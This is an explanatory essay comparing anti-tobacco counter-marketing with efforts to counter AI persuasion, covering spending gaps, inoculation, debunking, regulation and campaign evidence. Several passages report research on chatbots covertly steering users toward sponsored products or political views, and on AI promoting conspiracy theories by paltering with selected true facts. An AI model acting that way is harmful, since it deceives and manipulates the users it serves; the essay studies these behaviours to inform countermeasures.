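# What public health counter-marketing shows about countering AI persuasion

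## Counter-marketing and AI persuasion: the basic ideas

Counter-marketing is the use of paid or donated messages to reduce the effect of someone else's promotion. Its most familiar form is anti-smoking advertising, and over six decades public health agencies have also tried it against alcohol and drugs. AI persuasion is the use of AI-written messages or chatbot conversations to change what people believe or do. Companies and political groups have begun to pay for it. Like health agencies, anyone who wants to counter these efforts usually has less money than the persuader and must compete for the audience's limited attention.

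American tobacco companies spend more than $8.6 billion a year marketing cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, a yearly report on how US states use the money from their 1998 legal settlement with the industry. For fiscal year 2026, the states put $728.6 million into preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. The spending ratio, which is the persuader's spending divided by the counter-marketer's, is therefore nearly 12 to 1. Federal support is shrinking. The American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026* describes the federal smoking office as effectively dismantled and its national advertising campaign, Tips From Former Smokers, as ending in 2026.

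The 12-to-1 ratio compares whole budgets, though, and the gap in spending on messages alone may be much smaller. The CDC, the US federal public health agency, reports that price discounts to retailers made up 71.7% of the $8.01 billion that the largest cigarette companies spent on marketing in 2022. Discounts to wholesalers and payments to the trade for stocking, display and similar services bring the share to 96.2%. That leaves roughly $300 million for everything else, including ordinary advertisements. State budgets also pay for help with quitting as well as for messages.

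### Persuasion and the ways to answer it

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) defines persuasion as intentional, non-coercive and carried out through symbols, usually language. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that runs a chatbot.) By this definition, a discount on cigarettes is marketing but not persuasion, while a chatbot's recommendation of one product over another can be both. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help and, in some versions of the experiment, instructed the chatbot to steer them toward "sponsored" titles. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns now use AI to text back and forth with voters.

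The American Legacy Foundation's national Truth campaign, which began in 2000 with money from the tobacco settlement, is a standard example of counter-marketing. Its advertisements told young people how cigarette companies had tried to manipulate them. *Countermarketing Alcohol and Unhealthy Food* (Palmedo, Dorfman and colleagues, 2017) uses the word only for campaigns like this, which expose a producer's motives and present its marketing as unacceptable conduct. That definition would exclude an advertisement that only described lung cancer. A wider sense that includes such advertisements suits a comparison with AI better, because an answer to a chatbot may correct a false claim without mentioning who paid for the chatbot. The wider sense also covers free airtime, such as the slots that US broadcasters had to give anti-smoking messages from 1967 under the Fairness Doctrine.

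A counter-message is a single message, from a person or an AI, that answers another persuader. Examples include a Truth commercial and a chatbot reply that rebuts a false claim about vaccines.

Inoculation is a kind of counter-message that shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument or technique, with its refutation, before they meet the real one. The name comes from vaccination. Prebunking is inoculation as used in campaigns against misinformation, usually through short videos, games or texts. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), an overview of measures against misinformation, gives the example of a short game that shows players its common signs. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes lessons that target one false claim people are about to hear from those that target a general trick, such as cherry-picking evidence. Both kinds require their designers to guess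 what the persuader will do, which *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) lists among the method's weaknesses.

Debunking means correcting a false belief after a person already holds it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses DebunkBot, a chatbot that its designers instructed to argue users out of conspiracy theories the users had named themselves.

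A counter-message can also reduce belief in false claims by making people doubt everything. Researchers therefore try to measure discernment, which is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Someone shown ten true and ten false headlines has excellent discernment if they accept only the true ones, but none if they reject all twenty.

Warnings about the chatbot itself come in two easily confused forms. An identity label tells people only that they are dealing with an AI, as in "You are chatting with an automated assistant." Intent disclosure tells them what the operator has instructed the chatbot to persuade them of, as in "This assistant has instructions to recommend our sponsors' books." People may know they are dealing with an AI without knowing its instructions.

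### Receiving and accepting a message

A message persuades someone only if that person receives it, by coming across it and taking it in, and then accepts it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply these two steps, which come from the political scientist John Zaller, to chatbots. They point out that nearly all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because the participants have already agreed to read the message or hold the conversation. Outside a study, a campaign has to get people's attention first, by paying for advertisements, phone calls or visits to people's doors.

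In its simplest form the model is a multiplication:

share of the audience changed = reach × share of those reached who accept

Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives a message. In a town of 100,000 adults, a moving film that reached 5% of them and persuaded one viewer in ten would persuade 500 people. A dull poster that reached 80% and persuaded one viewer in a hundred would persuade 800.

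The multiplication is a simplification. People who agree to talk with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who scroll past it, so an acceptance rate among volunteers may not hold for the rest of the town. A third exposure may also add less than the first. And people can drop out at more than two points. The psychologist William McGuire divided the path from exposure to action into twelve steps, including attention, understanding, agreement, memory and a decision, according to a list published by The Communication Initiative, a network for development communication. If four in five people got through each step, fewer than seven in a hundred would get through all twelve.

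A counter-marketer faces the same losses and one more, because the counter-message has to reach the people the persuader reached. If the persuader reaches 80% of the town and the counter-marketer reaches 25%, and the two audiences overlap only by chance, then 20% of the town hears both sides and 60% hears only the persuader. The counter-marketer can buy more reach or try to cut the persuader's, for example by pressing for limits on where advertisements may run. Inoculation, debunking and disclosure aim to lower acceptance of the persuader's message, not its reach.

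### Measuring delivery

Advertisers measure delivery in impressions and gross rating points. An impression is one showing of a message to one person. Gross rating points express impressions relative to audience size. Advertisers usually calculate them by multiplying reach, the percentage of the audience that sees the advertisement, by frequency, the average number of times each person reached sees it. *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines*, an evaluation of the Tips From Former Smokers campaign, gives the example of a local television audience in which 75% of viewers see the advertisements twice in a week, for a total of 150 points. With 200,000 viewers in the area, this comes to 300,000 impressions. Advertisers pay for impressions by the thousand, so at $10 per thousand the week would cost $3,000.

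*Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* explains that the same total of 400 rating points in a month may mean that every adult saw four advertisements, or that half of them saw eight and the other half saw none. The choice between these campaigns matters for a counter-marketer with little money, because the second leaves half the country with only the persuader's version.

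Rating points measure the chance to see an advertisement. They are based on audience figures for the programmes around it, so they can include viewers who had left the room. *Effect of a Statewide Media Campaign on Smoking Cessation Among Florida Adults* treats it as an advantage that rating points do not depend on what people report about themselves. Smokers who already plan to quit may remember anti-smoking advertisements better than other smokers, so researchers who relied on memory could mistake the effect of those plans for an effect of the campaign. Researchers still have to ask people to find out who noticed an advertisement. In the surveys behind *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009*, interviewers described how a commercial began and counted it as recalled only if the respondent could say what happened in it.

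When some places receive more advertising than others, researchers look for a dose-response pattern, in which people exposed to more of a campaign change more. For example, weekly calls to a stop-smoking line might rise by 10 in a city that gets 100 rating points and by 20 in a similar city that gets 200. This pattern makes it more likely that the campaign caused the increase, but does not prove it, because an agency may have bought more airtime in the city where smokers were already more inclined to quit.

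Chatbots fit these units badly. A thirty-second commercial and a quarter of an hour of typed argument would each count as one impression.

### Measuring effect

Researchers measure a message's effect by comparing people who received it with a control group who received nothing, or something neutral such as a chat on an unrelated subject. The effect is the difference between the groups, which they report in three main units.

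- Percentage points compare two shares. If 45% of the people who saw an advertisement support a policy, against 41% of the control group, the effect is 4 percentage points.
- Points on a 0 to 100 scale compare two averages. If people who talked with a chatbot rate their agreement with a statement at 52 on average, and the control group rates it at 47, the effect is 5 points.
- Standard deviations compare an effect with the ordinary spread of answers. If ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average, the standard deviation is 25, and a shift of 5 points equals 0.2 standard deviations. This would carry a person from the middle of the control group to a position above about 58% of it.

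Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that used different questions, but the size of the unit depends on the group. Among people who mostly agree with each other, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would count as 0.5 standard deviations.

Published studies also use "percentage points" for different measures. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of people who support a policy, while Hackenburg and colleagues use it for the average shift on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. If everyone in a group moves from 60 to 65, the average rises by 5 points but no one changes sides. If one person in twenty instead moves from total opposition to total support, the average also rises by 5 points, but 5% of the group has changed sides.

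The timing of the measurement matters too, because a shift measured a minute after a conversation may fade within weeks. The choice of outcome also matters, and studies of AI persuasion mostly measure opinions, whereas evaluations of anti-smoking campaigns usually count attempts to quit. Opinions are much easier to change than habits, and a large effect on one does not imply an effect of any particular size on the other.

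### What AI changes

With AI, a persuasive message costs almost nothing to write. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a whole conversation at about five cents. The operator can tailor each message to its reader, so that one smoker reads about the price of cigarettes and another about the health of their children. Unlike a commercial, a chatbot can also respond to what a person has just typed, and it does so faster and at greater length than a human opponent could. Wardle and colleagues stress that the people who run such a system typically write a paragraph or so of instructions and do not choose the replies, so even they cannot list in advance the arguments that the public will meet. AI does not make it cheap to get someone into the conversation. Both counter-marketers and the persuaders they oppose can use AI in these ways.

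### Health campaigns as a comparison

Health campaigns are a useful comparison because they had organised, wealthy opponents who kept selling while the campaigns ran, and because researchers followed both sides for decades. The US National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media in Promoting and Reducing Tobacco Use* (2008) covers cigarette advertising, the advertising against it, and the industry's attempts to influence several states' campaigns. The record is strongest for tobacco, the subject of 57 of the 94 studies that Palmedo and colleagues gathered. Another 19 dealt with alcohol and 18 with food.

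The comparison has two main limits. Smoking is a single behaviour that researchers can count, and the facts about its harm are settled, so a health agency can tell people to quit with authority and later check how many did. A campaign against political persuasion has no comparable target. People disagree about immigration or the minimum wage partly because they want different things, so no public body could announce the right answer and measure progress toward it. The analogy is closer where AI persuasion rests on false claims of fact, or where it sells something, since purchases can also be counted.

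The other limit, in both selling and politics, is that counter-marketers may not know which claims need an answer or who has heard them. Cigarette advertisements were public, so health agencies could watch the same commercials as everyone else, work out whom they were for, and write a reply. A chatbot promotes things in private conversations that differ from person to person. Salvi and colleagues point out that it is hard for outsiders to audit such a system without access to its objectives and logs.

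## Four views on how to answer a better-funded persuader

Researchers disagree about how a counter-marketer with little money should respond to AI persuasion. Some would answer the persuader with better arguments, while others would train the audience in advance. A third group wants limits on the persuader, and a fourth doubts that chatbots will often get the chance to persuade anyone. Most of these researchers see some use in the other measures and disagree mainly about which deserves money and attention first.

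### Answer the message

On this view, a true, well-made reply can change people's minds even when the other side talks far more. The oldest evidence for it comes from tobacco control. According to *Overview and Conclusions*, the opening chapter of the National Cancer Institute's 2008 volume, US cigarette makers spent about $250 billion on advertising and promotion between 1940 and 2005. Yet the number of cigarettes smoked per adult each year fell from 4,345 in 1963 to about 1,654 in 2006. The institute traces the start of the decline to publicity about the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. It concludes from field experiments and population studies that mass media campaigns can keep young people from starting to smoke and encourage adults to quit.

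It is harder to show how much of the decline the campaigns caused. Taxes rose in the same decades, and workplaces and restaurants banned smoking. The institute notes that many of the studies that found less smoking looked at campaigns combined with other measures. Evaluators therefore look for changes that follow the advertising itself, such as larger changes in cities or weeks with more advertising.

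The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the case for AI in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Attempts to correct conspiracy theories have a poor record. The usual explanation is that believers need the theory, perhaps because it gives them a sense of control or makes them feel special, so evidence has little chance of changing their minds. The psychologists proposed instead that the corrections were too general. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on quite different evidence, and a committed believer often knows more about the subject than the sceptic they are arguing with. A leaflet doesn't address each reader's own reasons, but a language model has broad knowledge and can respond to exactly what a person wrote. When the psychologists had a model do this, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average.

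People might instead have been persuaded because they thought the machine was neutral, or because they relaxed in a conversation with something that does not judge them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed such features one at a time, and only an instruction to argue without facts weakened the effect much. They concluded that the evidence produces most of the effect and that people might be as persuasive if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, a health agency would not have to persuade the public to trust AI. It could use AI to find the right evidence for each person and let a nurse or a volunteer deliver it.

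The argument still needs true claims to have an advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, explain why they might. Once AI makes arguments very easy to produce, persuasiveness matters most, and a true claim should have more and better evidence behind it. They also give the opposing argument that a persuader who is free to invent evidence can choose whatever sounds most convincing. Their own experiments found no consistent advantage for truth in changing average beliefs, which is a serious problem for the argument. They did find that the AI moved what people were willing to post publicly away from conspiracy theories more than towards them.

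The evidence from tobacco and AI also supports different parts of this view. Television commercials reached smokers who had not asked for them, but gave everyone the same message. The AI dialogues tailored their answers to people who had already agreed to take part. Neither shows that a counter-marketer can combine broad reach with tailored replies.

### Prepare the audience

The Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek think that a reply usually comes too late. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) point out that people often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after they have accepted a correction, as the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and others described in 2012. Van der Linden and colleagues add that much misleading material contains no outright falsehood. A report can leave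 a wrong impression through its selection of facts, and a fact-checker would find nothing in it to mark as false.

There are also too many false claims to answer one by one, but they use the same techniques again and again. The same frightening style can be used in a story about vaccines, immigrants or breakfast cereal, so someone who learns to notice it should be able to recognize it in a story that no fact-checker has seen. The theory goes back to William McGuire, the psychologist who also drew up the twelve steps from exposure to action. Van der Linden and his colleagues tested a version on Instagram, where a 19-second advertisement warned viewers about fearmongering and showed them a harmless example, the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

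The Instagram video cost $8.25 per thousand impressions, so a counter-marketer who is short of money could buy 100,000 impressions for $825. A lesson about a technique may also work against many persuaders, including some whose identity and budget are unknown, whereas a rebuttal is useful against only one claim. In an article on the website 1619 Education, the psychologist Jay van Bavel calls inoculation "probably the most effective strategy".

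The weak point is the step from recognising a technique to resisting it. A person may see that a headline plays on fear and still believe it. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that recognition is only the first step in resistance and that their Instagram poll could not measure the later steps.

The technique must also be a fair sign that something is wrong. Frightening messages can be true, as anti-smoking advertisements with pictures of diseased lungs show. The Cambridge group replies that a communicator can give the same facts without exploiting people's feelings. They think inoculation makes people more aware of attempts to work on their emotions and leaves people to judge the claim for themselves.

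Chatbots pose a further problem because a persuasive one may not look manipulative. In three of the four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, most of the claims the AI made in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. The AI misled people by choosing and arranging true statements, a practice called paltering. This supports the Cambridge group's doubts about fact-checking, but it also means a lesson on fearmongering would give little protection. People would have to learn to ask what a calm, well-informed answer leaves out, which is much harder to teach in 19 seconds.

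### Change the rules

Sandra González-Bailón, a social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the vaccine analogy itself. She says in the same article that it "puts all the pressure on the individual", when the problem lies with the sources of misinformation and the companies that profit from its spread.

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who spent years designing the kind of measure they now criticise, set out the general form of this objection in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). They distinguish two ways of seeing a public problem. In the individual frame, or i-frame, the problem comes from people's weaknesses, and the remedy helps them choose better within the existing system. In the system frame, or s-frame, the remedy changes the rules, taxes or institutions. Calorie labels are an i-frame remedy, and a sugar tax is an s-frame one. Chater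 and Loewenstein compare the i-frame approach to advising slum tenants to boil their water and wash their hands when the law could require the landlord to provide clean water and sanitation.

One of their complaints is that individual remedies achieve little. They cite an analysis by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of 126 trials by two large US "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how governments present choices to the public. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in studies published in academic journals. They have similar doubts about misinformation research. They describe a 2017 experiment that warned people about misleading claims on climate change and gave them the refutations in advance. This partly worked, but they question whether anyone could do the same for the many and varied false claims in circulation. Teaching people to recognize misleading techniques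 partly addresses that doubt, because it doesn't require a separate refutation for each claim.

Their more important claim is that individual remedies weaken support for stronger ones. Loewenstein and two colleagues found that telling people about a possible nudge towards green energy reduced their support for a carbon tax. In Japan, households became less favourable to such a tax after researchers asked them to report their energy-saving actions. Individual remedies also take up governments' limited time and money. Research may favour them too, because researchers can easily send different letters to different taxpayers but can rarely test a new law on half a country. If policymakers accept only randomised trials as good evidence, the measures that are easiest to test will look like the best ones. This warning applies to research on AI persuasion, which consists largely of experiments on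 individuals.

Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies have learned to use the individual frame. The oil company BP promoted the personal carbon footprint, and drinks and packaging firms paid for the Keep America Beautiful campaign against litter. The cigarette industry also ran programmes that urged young people not to smoke. The National Cancer Institute found these generally ineffective and suspected that they had increased smoking in some groups. An AI company could pay for lessons in spotting manipulation while lobbying against limits on what sponsors may instruct its chatbot to do. Corporate involvement does not by itself show a motive to avoid regulation. Google's Jigsaw unit was a partner in the Instagram campaign, and nobody has shown that the campaign displaced any regulation.

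Tobacco is the pair's main success story. They credit the fall in US smoking, from around half of adults in the mid-1900s to below 15%, to cigarette taxes, laws on indoor smoking, limits on sales to adolescents, warning labels and lawsuits. Their list omits paid anti-smoking advertising, which those who favour answering the message see as central to the decline.

The National Cancer Institute's volume supports part of each account. It reports that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduce consumption, while partial bans lead companies to move their money into marketing that remains legal. A rule that covered sponsored answers in chatbots but not in search engines might likewise shift spending to search engines. Law can also help the opposing side reach an audience. The Fairness Doctrine, for example, gave anti-smoking messages airtime that health groups could not have bought.

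The claim about lost support for policy is less secure than the rest. Chater and Loewenstein cite a review of research on environmental behaviour that found only a small negative effect on such support. The drop in support for a carbon tax also disappeared once people learned how little the green-energy nudge would achieve. Loewenstein repeated this point in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, an interview with Jason Bittel about his and Chater's book for general readers, *It's on You* (2026). He has no objection to nudges that work and do not displace stronger policies. A counter-marketer could therefore run a campaign and also press for a law, if it is honest about how much the campaign can do. Messages may even help to pass the law. The National Cancer Institute found that news coverage favourable to tobacco control had prompted further change in communities,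 states and the country.

This view also faces a legal obstacle when applied to political persuasion. The institute notes that the US Constitution broadly protects even commercial speech about tobacco, and American courts protect political speech more strongly.

### The danger is smaller than feared

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (2026) question how often the persuader will be heard. They share Chen and colleagues' concern that experiments guarantee the persuader an audience. In ordinary use people choose the subject, and they seldom choose politics. The paper cites figures from the AI company Anthropic for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and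 about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, whose opinions are hardest to change.

Researchers who have shown that AI can be very persuasive accept part of this. Velez and his colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Kobi Hackenburg and others called people's willingness to sustain long political discussions with an AI a "critical bottleneck".

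A company might try to get round the bottleneck by having its chatbot raise the subject. Velez and his colleagues think this creates a dilemma. If the chatbot mentions the subject rarely and in passing, it persuades few people. If it argues often or forcefully, users notice, think it biased and may move to a competitor. Outsiders can notice too, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which quickly became news. In the field experiment that gives their paper its title, a chatbot that argued discreetly against its users' views on universal basic income had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

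Counter-marketers also have few chances to reach people. A health agency's debunking chatbot, for example, has to wait until somebody wants to talk to it. If Velez and his colleagues are right, the agency would have little reason to spend heavily on matching every argument a hostile chatbot could make. They would have researchers measure how often persuasive content actually reaches people, and have independent auditors compare chatbots' answers to the same questions over time.

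They also qualify the claim. They tested one issue that few people feel strongly about, gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not specially train it to persuade. Even an effect this small could matter in a close election, and openings for persuasion may become more common as people bring more of their lives to chatbots.

Their argument applies less well to selling. A person who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already raised the subject, so the chatbot needs no pretext to recommend a sponsor's book. The argument also offers little reassurance about political campaigns that use AI to text voters, since the campaign starts those conversations and can pay to start more. It is strongest in the situation they studied, where the owner of a general-purpose chatbot tries to change its users' politics without telling them.

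### The facts in dispute

The four views rest on different expectations about six matters of fact.

- **Did anti-smoking campaigns succeed while the industry outspent them?** If smoking fell because of the campaigns themselves, even where taxes and laws stayed the same, the record favours answering the message. If campaigns worked only alongside those measures, it favours changing the rules.
- **Why did alcohol and drug campaigns achieve less?** Poor or badly aimed messages would leave room for better ones. If the cause was that alcohol companies remained free to advertise, the case for rules gains. Illegal drugs have no lawful advertiser to restrain, so failure there would suggest limits to what messages can do.
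- **Does inoculation last, and does it work on large audiences outside the laboratory?** Preparing the audience needs both, and it needs people to act on what they recognise. If the lesson fades or changes only their answers to a quiz, Chater and Loewenstein's doubts apply with full force.
- **Does it protect people to know what a chatbot has been told to persuade them of?** Chater and Loewenstein count disclosures of conflicts of interest among the individual remedies, because a law may require the notice but each reader has to act on it. If intent disclosure makes people resist, it would be a cheap way to prepare them. If they change their minds just as much after reading it, the remaining option is to restrict the instructions themselves.
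- **Can AI counter-messages match AI persuasion?** Answering the message becomes far more attractive if accurate replies do as well as misleading arguments or better. If false arguments are equally persuasive, the side that reaches more people will tend to win, and rules about accuracy or sponsorship become more important.
- **What does a spending gap do to the outcome?** If people rarely have persuasive conversations whatever the persuader spends, Velez and his colleagues are right that the danger is smaller than it looks. If extra money keeps buying extra influence, a counter-marketer with a small budget has the strongest reason to seek limits on the other side.

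## Whether anti-smoking campaigns won while outspent

American television carried both cigarette commercials and regular anti-smoking messages for only three and a half years, from July 1967 to the start of 1971. Before that, anti-smoking messages were rare and seldom ran in prime time, and afterwards the cigarette commercials were gone. Those years come closest to the situation of countering AI persuasion, because the tobacco companies had more money and were still advertising on television.

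### One reply for every three commercials

The replies began with a letter in December 1966, according to *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit appeals court decision that settled the matter. In it, a citizen named John Banzhaf asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He argued that by showing youthful, sophisticated people enjoying cigarettes, the commercials made a case for smoking, though he did not accuse any of them of lying. The station had therefore aired one side of a controversial public issue, and the commission's Fairness Doctrine required it to air the other. WCBS replied that it had covered smoking and health in its news programmes and had run five free announcements for the American Cancer Society. It also doubted that the rule applied to commercials.

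The FCC, which licenses American broadcasters, sided with Banzhaf on 2 June 1967. It refused him the equal time he wanted but told stations that carried cigarette commercials to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. Each station could choose the messages and when to run them. The FCC later added that cigarette companies had no right to free time to respond.

Broadcasters and cigarette companies challenged the ruling in court, and so did Banzhaf, who still wanted equal time. The judges upheld the FCC. They thought that a person who hears a hundred "yeses" for each "no" is not properly informed when the evidence points to "no", and that a debate is not a fair test of an argument's truth when only one side can afford sustained airtime. But they approved the ruling on the narrow grounds that cigarettes threatened life in normal use and that the government had already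 recognised the danger.

The ruling set no ratio of anti-smoking messages to cigarette commercials. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*, a chapter of the National Cancer Institute's 2008 volume, describes a common practice of about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) reports that the networks aired 1,560 anti-smoking messages in 1970, with a market value of $75 million. Cigarette companies spent $217 million on television and radio that year, according to historical figures in the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), or just under three times the value of the anti-smoking messages.

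### What the replies did to smoking

The National Cancer Institute cites an estimate that the anti-smoking messages lowered consumption by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while the companies' advertising raised it by 95. The reduction is about an eighth of what the average adult smoked in 1963. Since three commercials aired for each anti-smoking message, one message would have had about seventeen times the effect of one commercial. This gap is easier to believe because the anti-smoking messages were new. Smokers had watched cigarette commercials for years, so another one probably added little, whereas the case against smoking had seldom appeared on evening television.

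Smokers had other reasons to cut down in those years. The Surgeon General's report came out in January 1964, and packs carried a health warning from 1966. State and local governments raised cigarette taxes 23 times in 1965, after no more than a dozen increases in any of the previous 14 years. Lewit and colleagues compared four earlier studies of national consumption. Three attributed a significant fall to the replies, while the fourth, by Ippolito, Murphy and Sant, attributed the whole fall to a delayed response to the 1964 report. All four treated the Fairness Doctrine as either on or off, so none could show whether smoking fell further when stations aired more messages.

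Lewit and colleagues studied teenagers, using a national health survey that interviewed 12- to 17-year-olds out of their parents' hearing between March 1966 and March 1970. They had 1,814 interviews from before the anti-smoking ads began and 3,494 from the years when the ads ran. After adjusting for cigarette prices, family income, parents' schooling and other differences, they found that the smoking rate was 3.0 percentage points lower once the ads had begun, a drop of about a fifth from the earlier rate of 14.6%. They found little or no effect on how many cigarettes teenagers smoked.

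The effect was largest in the first year, at 5.2 points. It was 2.1 and 2.6 points in the next two years, and those estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. The survey also covered too short a period to separate the effect of the replies from other changes in those years. Lewit and colleagues thought the underlying trend in teenage smoking was upward, which would make their estimate too small. The estimate would be too large if teenagers were still absorbing the news of 1964. The researchers also found no clear dose-response pattern. The link between smoking and the estimated number of anti-smoking messages each teenager had seen was significant in one version of their model but not in others.

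### Why the industry accepted a ban

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, a senior figure in the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, told the Senate that the industry was willing to take cigarette commercials off the air by September 1970. His one condition was an exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could withdraw together. Congress passed a ban the next year, and it took effect at the start of January 1971.

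In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), the political scientist Gideon Doron explained why the cigarette industry might want a ban on its own television and radio advertising. Six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. In Doron's account, they advertised mainly to win smokers from one another, and none could safely stop alone. The anti-smoking messages shrank the market for all six. A ban would end both kinds of message, save the companies money and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. In 1968 the investment firm Smith Barney estimated that leaving television and radio would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies.

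Once the cigarette commercials stopped, stations no longer had to balance them with anti-smoking messages. They aired almost 80% fewer of these messages than in 1969, according to Lewit and colleagues, and ran many of them at hours when young people were unlikely to be watching. Health groups could not afford to buy airtime. Meanwhile, the tobacco companies moved into print and billboards. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on newspaper advertising rose from $14.7 million in 1970 to $59.3 million in 1971, and on billboards and posters from $11.7 million to $60.6 million.

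Doron compares cigarettes per person, which fell 2.6% a year in 1968–70, with total sales, which rose 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. These measures differ because a growing population pushes up total sales even if nobody smokes more. The contrast is smaller but still there in the Federal Trade Commission's figures for total sales alone. The companies sold slightly fewer cigarettes in 1970 than in 1967, then sold more every year until 1981.

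Price accounts for some of that growth. The federal tax stayed at 8 cents a pack while other prices rose, so the real price of cigarettes fell by about 6% between 1970 and 1974. Lewit and Coate estimated that a 1% cut in price raises adult smoking by about 0.4%. At that rate, the fall in price would account for an increase of roughly 2.4%, but sales rose by 11%. Population growth must explain part of the difference, and the loss of the replies may explain some of the rest.

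Supporters of the ban argued that the replies had failed with teenagers, citing government surveys in which smoking among 12- to 18-year-olds rose from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970. Lewit and colleagues answered that the 1968 survey could not serve as a baseline because the replies were already on the air and at their most effective. They estimated that the ban lowered teenage smoking by about 0.6 percentage points and judged it no better or worse than the policy it replaced.

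### State campaigns and what happened when they stopped

The United States then had no systematic national anti-smoking advertising until 2000. States filled some of the gap, starting with Minnesota, whose programme cost about $1.6 million a year, or 37 cents per resident. The National Cancer Institute reports that between 1986 and 1989 the share of adults who smoked fell by 16.3% in Minnesota and by 8.7% in the rest of the country.

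The industry opposed the Minnesota campaign mainly through politics. It recruited grocers and labour unions as allies and raised its spending on lobbying in the state from an average of $63,000 a year in 1980–85 to about $230,000 in 1987–92. In 1990 the legislature cut the programme's budget by a third, and the governor cited its success as a reason. His successor ended the advertising three years later. From 1993 to 1997 cigarette consumption per person rose by 3.1% in Minnesota while it fell nationally. This contrast is fairly good evidence that the programme had worked. However, the programme included more than advertisements, and a small tax increase had paid for it.

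Florida's much larger "truth" campaign began in 1998 as part of a youth programme with a $78 million budget, and the American Legacy Foundation later took the idea nationwide. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) used eight telephone surveys, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. By the end of the first year, 96% of those surveyed knew of the campaign. The share who had smoked in the past month fell by 31.3% between September 1998 and May 2001.

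By then the legislature had begun to cut the money, first to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and then to $1 million in 2003. Smoking still fell by a further 14.6% by 2004, when nearly two-thirds of the teenagers could identify the campaign even though it had been off the air for about three years. By December 2006 few could identify it, and smoking among those aged 16 and over had risen by 21.2% since 2004.

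Dietz and colleagues concluded that the campaign's benefits had stopped and might be reversing, but their evidence is stronger for the halt than for the reversal. They called the rise among older teenagers significant on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction the researchers predicted. On an ordinary two-sided test, a change that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The rise among all the teenagers was not significant on either test. They surveyed no other state for comparison, so they could not tell whether teenagers elsewhere were changing in the same way. Even so, the delay makes sense, because teenagers who had grown up with the campaign were leaving the age group and younger ones who had barely seen it were taking their place.

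### National campaigns

Matthew Farrelly of RTI International, a research institute, and his co-authors estimated that the national "truth" campaign kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years. Weir, Cantrell and colleagues (2018) cite that estimate in *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* and report that a revived version of the campaign cost $162 million in 2014–16, less than half what the original cost in 2000–02. The original therefore cost more than $324 million in three years, or more than $700 for each young person in the estimate. Weir and colleagues also cite a stricter count of nearly 170,000 lifetime smoking habits prevented, which would cost at least $1,900 each. Several of them worked for the Truth Initiative, the renamed foundation that runs the campaign.

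The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched its The Real Cost campaign for 12- to 17-year-olds in 2014. The advertisements covered damage to skin and teeth, loss of control through addiction, and the chemicals in smoke. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people in 75 local media markets who had never smoked. They interviewed them before the launch and up to three times afterwards, played them recent advertisements and asked how often they had seen each one. The odds of trying a first cigarette were 30% lower among those who reported frequent exposure than among those who reported little or none.

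From this, the researchers estimated that the campaign kept about 350,000 young people from starting to smoke between February 2014 and March 2016. Roughly 900,000 young Americans were trying their first cigarette each year, so the campaign would have prevented about one start in seven. The researchers do not report what the campaign cost.

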